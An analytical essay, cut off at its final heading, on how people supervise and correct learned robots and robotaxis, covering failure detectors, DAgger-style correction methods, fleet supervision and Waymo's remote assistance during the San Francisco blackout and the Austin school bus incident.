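A robot can do the wrong thing skilfully and without hesitation. When Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, its success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%. They suspect that it sometimes ignored the negation and repeated a movement it had learned. A policy that does this may show no sign of uncertainty, because it is carrying out a familiar movement well. Comparing the predicted outcome with the instruction, as Yuan and colleagues do, seems a more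 promising way to catch such errors than measuring the policy's confidence.

### Missed failures and needless questions

Any detector can catch more failures by having the robot ask for help more often. *SAFE* argues that a missed failure can be much more catastrophic than a false alarm. That is true of a single event, but the harm from false alarms adds up over many events.

The dishwasher example from the first section shows when a robot should ask for help. Suppose answering the robot takes one minute and always prevents the failure. If a broken glass takes 45 minutes to deal with, asking is worthwhile when the chance of breaking one is above 1/45, or about 2%. For a plastic cup that takes five minutes to pick up, the threshold is 20%, and for the heirloom bowl it is 0.2%. If the person prevents only half the failures they are asked about, all these thresholds double. These detectors use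 a single alarm rate for every object, so the robot will ask too often about cups and too rarely about the bowl.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the robot improves. Take a detector that catches 70% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successful runs:

| In 1,000 runs | Robot fails 200 times | Robot fails 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 140 | 14 |
| False alarms | 120 | 147 |
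| Share of alarms that are real | 54% | 9% |
| Failures missed | 60 | 6 |

The better robot interrupts its owner 161 times to report 14 real problems. Most owners would start dismissing the alarms, and the detector would then prevent very little. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the remaining failures. The problem gets worse when one person handles requests from many robots and several arrive at once.

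A robot that asks for help may also lead its owner to stop watching when it is silent, since the owner could reasonably take silence to mean that things are going well. With the less reliable robot in the table, 60 of the 740 silent runs (about 8%) still fail. That is better than the 20% failure rate without a detector, but an owner who had stopped watching would not see those failures happen. None of these papers tested whether people respond this way, though the takeover research suggests that they would.

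### Whether the alarm comes in time

A robot that asks before it moves can usually wait for an answer, and waiting only delays the task. An alarm during movement helps only if it comes early enough for somebody to act before the damage happens.

There is little evidence on how early a robot can warn a person that it will fail. *SAFE* measures detection time as a fraction of the run, not in seconds. In one simulated test, its detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector had probably learned to recognize difficult starting positions. Such an early warning is useful because the person can take over before anything goes wrong.

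The researchers also compared the alarms with when people watching the videos thought someone should step in. The detector's alarm often came first, but the comparison makes the detector look faster than it was, because the annotators marked some failures only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed several grasps, and they marked runs that timed out at the very end. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen and after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

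In INSIGHT's failed runs, the version with strong labels first asked for help at about step 6 of 15, and the version with weak labels at about step 8. Karli and colleagues say that the version with strong labels often asked before a failure became irreversible, while the other sometimes asked only after the robot had stopped making progress. The scores for SAFECAST don't measure how early the alarm came.

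SAFE tested its detector on runs in which nobody intervened, so its results show how well the detector recognizes failures but not how many a person could have prevented. A glass that slips from a gripper 90 centimetres above the floor lands in 0.43 seconds, while drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Those drivers were already sitting at the controls, and someone in the next room would need much longer.

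Bainbridge's advice for failures that unfold within seconds therefore applies here too. The robot has to respond by itself and can ask for help afterwards. Designers also have to give it a safe way to pause, because an arm that stopped halfway through pouring boiling water would leave the kettle tipped.

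## Taking over from a learned robot and training it on the correction

When a person takes over from a robot that has gone wrong, they usually rescue only the current task. If the robot records the correction, engineers can also train its policy on it and make the same mistake less likely. Corrections are especially useful because they come from situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out.

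### Why copied behaviour drifts

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recordings of a person doing the task, but a skilled person seldom makes mistakes that the policy could learn to correct. A good driver, for example, stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the policy steers slightly wrong, it reaches positions the driver never visited, where it is more likely to steer wrong again.

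*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can build up. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations an expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. If ε is 0.1% and the policy never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it. If the policy always recovered immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

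Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. The expert does the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs the robot, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
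4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a test.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on expert laps kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help because they were nearly identical. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on expert recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of getting unstuck.

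DAgger also has a mathematical guarantee, but its strength depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. The extra cost grows roughly in proportion to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the kart game u is small, because the expert can steer back. If a robot drops a glass, the expert can't undo it, so u is large and the guarantee is weak for the errors that matter most for safety.

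### Who decides when to switch

In DAgger's basic form, the expert says what they would do but has no control over the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this produces poor advice, because people steer by watching how the machine responds. Some versions of DAgger give the expert partial control by choosing at random, with weighted odds, whether the robot carries out the expert's action or its own at each step. The controls then seem to lag, and people may overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by trying to counter its movements.

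In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the person watches the robot, takes over when they think it has become unsafe, and keeps full control until they hand it back. Only the actions they take while in control become training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In the test drives, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The drives were too short to establish how large the difference is.

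The takeovers also helped show when the policy was dangerous. The researchers trained several neural networks as one policy and used the disagreement among their outputs to measure its doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the expert took over and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in positions where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started in positions where it was below. However, an expert who habitually took over late would probably make the threshold too high.

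Human gating requires constant attention, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly. It is also impractical when one person supervises many robots. The alternative is robot gating, in which software determines when to call in the person.

### ThriftyDAgger's two estimates

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) use novelty and risk to decide when the robot should hand control to a human supervisor. To estimate novelty, they train several versions of the policy on different samples of the supervisor's data and measure how much the proposed actions differ. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success discounted slightly.

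Each estimate triggers requests for help that the other would not. The main test task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When the ring is just above the cylinder, the situation is familiar, so novelty alone would not trigger a request, even though a small error there ruins the attempt. The risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so high novelty triggers a request whatever the estimated risk. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, but in only 49 if the researchers left out either estimate. It succeeded in 57 after training with HG-DAgger and 24 after behavioural cloning.

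The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The software then sets a novelty threshold and a risk threshold, each of which 1% of previously visited states exceed, so the total can approach twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

The robot takes control back under stricter conditions. Its estimated risk must be below the median for states it has visited, and its proposed action must be close to the person's. A single threshold would work badly. Suppose the robot asked for help above a risk of 0.80 and took over again below it. With the ring wedged against the cylinder, the risk is 0.81 and the person takes over. They lift the ring slightly, the risk falls to 0.79, and the robot takes control and wedges the ring again. A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

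Flipping back and forth is expensive for the person. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = number of switches × (delay per switch + actions per intervention).

If each switch adds 10 steps of delay, five interventions of 4 actions each have a burden of 5 × (10 + 4) = 70. One intervention of 20 actions has a burden of 10 + 20 = 30, although the person takes 20 actions in both cases.

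### One person with three robots

Hoque and colleagues then asked 10 people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task in sessions of 350 steps. With robot gating, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they played no game and watched all three robots. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which are earlier robot-gated methods, signal for help when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's.

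| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who only watched the robots completed fewer tasks and reported more frustration and mental effort than people who played cards and waited for ThriftyDAgger's requests for help. Watching three robots at once is hard, and a person has to guess which one is about to fail.

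Even with ThriftyDAgger, the person spent 179 of 350 steps, or 51% of their time, helping. At that rate, one person could manage at most about six such robots, and only if they had no card game to play and no two robots ever needed help at once.

### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

With more robots, requests for help will overlap, so the system needs a way to choose among them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets in which all the robots run the same policy and learn from every correction. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, which again prevents rapid switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is free.

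The best rule in the tests gave priority to robots that were stuck, then to robots that were uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it left stuck robots idle, because a policy at that stage gets stuck so often that supervisors could have spent all their time on resets and none on teaching it.

To compare rules, the researchers measured return on human effort (ROHE):

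ROHE = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the researchers counted human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 supervisors and 100 robots complete 4,000 tasks using 40,000 steps of human time. The ROHE is 0.1 × 4,000/401, or about 1.0. If they complete only 3,000 tasks but use 20,000 steps, the ROHE rises to about 1.5. The measure therefore suits a company whose main expense is supervisors better than one that needs the extra 1,000 tasks.

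In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the alternatives, but the supervisors were trained programs that never got tired or confused. With four real arms pushing cubes and two people helping over the internet, the rule was only slightly better than the others. One reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, and a policy trained on both looks uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

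ROHE is also a poor measure of safety. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The rule with the highest ROHE also led to more drops than the alternatives, perhaps because robots that got quick resets had more chances to drop the cube again. A drop lowers ROHE only through lost tasks and the five steps of human time that a reset takes. For a robot that could injure someone, designers would have to add a much larger penalty.

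### The moment of the switch

Fleet-DAgger assumes that supervisors can move between robots instantly and always know what is happening. In practice, a supervisor has to work out what the robot was doing and then connect to it safely.

Operators often steer a robot arm by moving a smaller arm, which the robot copies joint by joint, and the two are rarely in the same pose when the operator takes over. If their elbows differ by 20 degrees and the robot accepts 50 position commands a second, the first command would require the robot's elbow to turn at 1,000 degrees a second. Designers can prevent this jump by using motors to move the small arm into the robot's pose before the switch. They can also send only changes in position, so that the robot moves five centimetres left when the operator's hand does, wherever the hand started. A keyboard also avoids the jump but is a clumsy way to control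 an arm.

Delay is a problem even after the poses match. If a command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the arm is moving at half a metre per second, the arm travels 15 centimetres before the correction has any effect. Kelly and colleagues warn that the operator may then overcorrect. Where stopping is safe, the robot should stop before handover. A VLA that plans a short sequence of movements at a time also needs software that discards the remaining movements at handover, or they may conflict with the operator's commands.

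The person and the software both need a clear signal of who is in control. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. This is sensible because people naturally grab the wheel in an emergency and are unlikely to press the button by accident. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. With ThriftyDAgger, software decides when to switch in both directions, so it could take control back while the person is partway through a movement. On a real robot, the person would need a clear warning and a way to refuse.

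### Learning from corrections on real robots

Recent systems combine corrections with the robot's own practice. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practised each task, while expert operators watched some of the attempts and took over when the robot went wrong.

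A second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used it to label each action as positive if it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set amount, and negative otherwise. They trained the VLA on both good and bad actions with these labels, then prompted it for positive actions. On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

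Amin and colleagues did not rely on corrections alone. They say that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Yet they labelled every human correction as positive, which assumes that the expert was always right and would treat a hurried grab at the controls as a good example.

*BEE* (2026) deals with this by predicting how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. For example, people inserting a plug might agree closely on its sideways position but approach from different heights. The policy would then stay close to the sideways position people use but have more freedom to vary the height. BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the fewest interventions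 on every real-world task.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) uses only 5 to 8 human corrections per task and doesn't retrain the VLA. Instead, a vision-language model proposes explanations for the corrections. For example, someone who steers the arm around a mug may want it to avoid that mug, all fragile objects or that part of the table. The system turns the explanations into penalties on certain movements, checks them, and uses them to steer the VLA as it runs. This could make a correction useful in places where nobody demonstrated it, but a wrong explanation would affect the robot's movements just as widely.

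### Correcting a surgical robot in words

A person can also correct a robot by speaking to it, without having to match a controller to the robot's pose. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot with two learned policies. The high-level policy generates instructions in words based on the scene, and the low-level policy turns them into movements. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the high-level policy produces an ordinary instruction for the current task, a corrective one such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which instruction the low-level policy receives.

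To teach recovery, the researchers deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and showed it how to continue. This gives the policy the kind of data DAgger was designed to collect, but because people choose the mistakes, they may overlook some the robot would make. The researchers also fine-tuned the high-level policy with language while the robot was operating, a form of DAgger in which the expert's label is a sentence.

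The training set had about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* puts the video at 17 hours, or about 3.4 seconds per demonstration, so each one covers a small part of the operation. The robot then successfully completed the clipping and cutting stages on all eight new gallbladders without human help. It made mistakes, such as aiming a clip at both tubes instead of one, and corrected them itself.

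Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. The organs were also outside the body, where tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing, though the robot still performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood.

Periop Leader (2025) reports that the robot also responded to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head". Such a command changes the robot's goal, but the low-level policy still controls the arms. Spoken commands are convenient for small adjustments but too slow for an emergency, since the robot could cut the wrong tube before the surgeon finished the sentence. They also work only if the robot follows them. The VLAs in Fei and colleagues' tests often did not respond to a changed instruction, though SRT-H's training specifically included corrective instructions.

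### Do fewer interventions mean a safer robot?

Companies and researchers often treat a falling number of interventions as a sign of progress. BEE's result supports this reading because its interventions were low while its success rate was high. The count alone is much weaker evidence. In Hoque and colleagues' ring task, the trained robots made 20 further attempts with each method while a person was available to help:

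| Method | Interventions per successful attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.33 | 12 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.15 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.39 | 18 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 11 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 17 of 20 |

The robot with the fewest interventions failed eight times, while the full version of ThriftyDAgger succeeded every time with about four times as many interventions. The counts leave out interventions during failed attempts. But a company that chose by these counts alone would have picked one of the worst robots.

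With robot gating, the number of requests for help depends partly on a setting. Halving ThriftyDAgger's budget will roughly halve the number of requests from the same policy without making the robot any safer.

With human gating, the count also depends on the supervisor:

interventions = robot errors × share the supervisor catches + unnecessary interventions.

Suppose a robot makes 20 dangerous errors a week. A new supervisor catches 18 of them and also steps in six times unnecessarily. Six months later the robot still makes 20 dangerous errors a week, but the supervisor has relaxed, catches only eight and steps in once unnecessarily. Weekly interventions have fallen from 24 to 9, while uncaught errors have risen from 2 to 12. An operator who looks at a phone, as in Tempe, may record no interventions until there is a crash.

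Supervisors can also see an error and let it pass. That is reasonable for a badly folded shirt, but people who have often watched a robot arm swing close to a colleague without contact may stop treating such close passes as errors. If engineers train only on corrections, the policy never learns to keep the arm away from people. A manager who rewards low intervention counts makes this worse, because supervisors can lower their counts by letting errors pass.

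A rising count can be good news, because it may mean that supervisors have become more alert or that the company has started giving the robot harder work.

To interpret the intervention count, a company needs to know what share of errors its supervisors catch. It could find out by planting harmless faults, as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If supervisors catch six of ten planted faults and make nine justified interventions a week, the robot probably makes about 15 errors a week. This estimate is sound only if the planted faults are about as easy to notice as real ones. The company should also review recordings of runs without interventions, since those contain the errors supervisors missed or tolerated.

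## Waymo's remote assistants: a few people helping thousands of cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has no supervisors in its cars, and nobody watches a particular car remotely. The car's software determines when to call for human help, as the robots' software did in the ThriftyDAgger experiments. Each person in those experiments helped three robots, while Waymo has about 43 cars for every assistant on duty, and its cars carry passengers through city traffic.

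### How a car gets an answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Waymo (2026) replied that when one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, the car's software sends a question to a pool of remote assistants. An available assistant with the right certification answers it, then returns to the pool to take requests from other cars. The questions range from whether a passenger has left a mess to how to get around an obstacle.

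The software keeps control of the car throughout. Waymo says the car itself resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers, and can reject a suggested path. In one of the company's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

This makes remote assistance much less sensitive to delay than teleoperation. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Someone steering it from abroad would see the road as it looked 3.4 metres back, and the car would move another 3.4 metres before their command arrived. For an assistant, the delay only adds a fraction of a second to an answer that takes a few seconds.

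Waymo has one tool that comes close to teleoperation. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock would take about 300 people working 40 hours a week, though some news reports describe 70 as the number Waymo employs. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses overseas staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A more experienced team, all in the United States,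 handles collisions and talks to the police.

Waymo also reports about 400,000 rides a week, which works out to roughly 34 rides per hour for each assistant on duty. Whether that is a light or heavy workload depends on how often the cars request help, a figure Waymo treats as a trade secret.

A Waymo assistant gets a stream of short tasks instead of the long uneventful drive Uber gave its operator in Tempe, so boredom is less of a danger. Waymo also bans personal phones from the room. But each question comes from a street the assistant wasn't watching a moment earlier, and they have seconds to understand it. Waymo measures assistants on speed as well as accuracy.

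### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

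Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected intersections without much trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections until they received one. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo let rides in progress continue because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

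Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, a stop where the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to move the car. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders.

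Both also describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. The 829 cars averaged 1.9 long stops each.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the exact failure rate at dark signals is unknown, but it was lower than about one long stop for every 4.4 signals crossed. In total, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours during these stops. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

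According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. People at the scene could not reach anyone able to fix the problem, so their only option was to get into the car and move it themselves.

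The cars also had a poor fallback if nobody responded. They stayed put, and a car stopped in an intersection can hold up everyone behind it.

### How the requests piled up

A small increase in how often cars request help can overwhelm the remote assistants. This example uses invented request rates because Waymo does not publish its own.

Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive per minute and the assistants have time to spare. Now suppose 1,000 of those cars enter a blackout and each send a request every 10 minutes. Those cars send 100 requests a minute and the other 2,000 send about 67, for a total of 167, so the backlog grows by 27 requests a minute.

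It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. The queue settles when enough cars are standing still to bring new requests down to 140 a minute:

| Invented scenario | Requests per minute at first | Time per request once the queue settles | Cars waiting or getting an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 cars ask every 30 minutes | 100 | 0.5 min | 50 |
| 1,000 of them ask every 10 minutes | 167 | 2.7 min | 375 |
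| 1,000 of them ask every 5 minutes | 267 | 6.7 min | 940 |

The last row shows what could happen if stopped cars caused more requests. Some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout, according to a legal analysis from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. Clearing such gridlock may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each assistant sees one car's question at a time.

This is hard to foresee from normal operation. If cars request help independently, a fleet that averages 100 requests a minute will almost never send 140 in one minute. A company could run for years with 70 people and conclude that it had plenty. In a blackout, the requests share a cause and arrive together. Cars that normally resolve most of their own questions were also waiting for confirmation at dark signals, so the queue couldn't clear as it usually does.

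In the worst of these scenarios, doubling the staff would be enough, but Waymo would need 70 more certified people within minutes on a Saturday evening. Another company, Zoox, takes cars out of service when its remote staff get too busy, according to its letter to Markey. Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there don't need to contact an assistant at a dark signal, its product director explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert.

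In the example, this would bring the rate back to about 100 a minute. Whether it makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often assistants used to say no, and Waymo hasn't published that either. The checks may have been unnecessary, like most of KnowNo's requests in the kitchen.

### How many robots can one person handle?

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it:

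fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The extra 1 is the robot the person is dealing with while the others run. For a fan-out of 43 with 30-second interactions, each car must drive without help for 42 × 0.5 = 21 minutes between requests.

This is a best case because it assumes that no robot has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. If each of the cars above waits an average of 30 seconds for help, the fan-out falls from 43 to 22. In their drone simulation, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. Waymo's system avoids part of this problem by sending each request straight to a free assistant, so nobody has to notice that a car needs help.

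People also start making more mistakes before they are fully busy. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16, and the researchers suggested that it starts to decline once people are busy about 70% of the time. In the invented example, the assistants are busy 71% of the time on an ordinary day. Retargeting missiles is harder than answering a question about a traffic light, so the threshold may not carry over, but a company that staffs for the average workload has less spare capacity than the calculation indicates.

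One person supervised far more robots in OFFSET, a programme on robot swarms run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a commander who directed about 100 drones and ground vehicles at an army training site. They used an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload from five components. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

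That evidence comes from one team's field exercise, and commanding a swarm is very different from assisting Waymo's cars. A swarm commander gives an order to a group, such as to surround a building, and software works out which robot goes where. The order takes about the same effort for 5 robots as for 50. Waymo's assistants answer one car at a time, so their work grows with every request. The company's blackout fix is closer to swarm command, since one message to the fleet replaces hundreds of separate answers. If somebody marks the wrong area, though, every car there gets the same bad information. Hoque and colleagues' Fleet-DAgger, which sends helpers to the robots with the highest priority, would reduce the harm from a queue but not the number of requests.

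### A school bus in Austin

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the second case, in which there was no queue or shortage of staff. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

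Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights or answered in a hurry, and the traffic still moving past the bus could have suggested that the signals were off. The assistant was also asked two questions in one, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active.

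Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It can't check an answer about the bus's lights in the same way, because to reject the answer it would have to rely on the same uncertain estimate that led it to request help.

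Even very accurate assistants will sometimes overrule a car that was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks this question in 1,000 situations where it thinks there is an 80% chance that the signals are active, and that its estimate is correct. The assistants are right 98% of the time:

| | Signals active | Signals off |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 800 | 200 |
| Assistant answers "No" | 16 | 196 |

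Of the 212 "No" answers, 16 (7.5%) are wrong. If illegally passing a bus that is loading children is a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. A second assistant's "No" would lower the chance to 0.17% if the two assistants' errors were independent, which is still above the threshold, and their errors wouldn't be independent because both would be looking at the same pictures. It is better for the car to wait until the bus leaves or folds in its stop arms, which usually takes about a minute.

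Waiting at a dark traffic signal, by contrast, blocks traffic, and the car can usually detect without help whether the intersection is clear. Waymo's cars still waited for answers at dark signals, while one in Austin acted on a single answer when waiting would have caused little disruption. For each kind of question, designers could separately set what the car does without an answer and how much confirmation it needs before acting on one.

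Waymo cars also passed school buses illegally in cases other than the Austin error, though those may have had different causes. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The Austin error came a month after the recall, and another incident followed two days later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more on 25 March.

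### When the car doesn't ask

A system that waits for the car's request depends on the car detecting that it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that the cars hit nothing.

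Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars driving into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

It isn't clear whether any of these cars contacted an assistant. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to ask for help, and nobody is watching to step in. Adding assistants or moving them closer wouldn't help in that case. The cars also share software, which may be why three of them made the same mistake in the same place. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly.

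### The crash record

Waymo's strongest argument is that its cars rarely hurt anyone. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It told San Francisco's supervisors that the figure for their city was 88%. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

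Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on a fair estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets. But even if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate by a factor of two, a 90% reduction would still be an 80% reduction. There is much less evidence on deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two in 127 million miles.

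The record is also evidence about remote assistance, because it includes any crash that followed from an assistant's bad answer. If assistants often sent cars into danger, it should show up in these figures. In Austin, moreover, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, at least four of whom passed it before the Waymo did.

The crash rate leaves out harm that occurs without a collision. A patient can die because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, but Waymo's crash statistics would not include that death, or an illegal pass in which no child happened to step out. These harms are hard to compare with the crashes that Waymo avoids, partly because the company doesn't publish the length of its stoppages or the error rate of its assistants. The blackout's effects also came all at once, when the city needed its ambulances and fire engines more than usual.

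### Rules for remote staff

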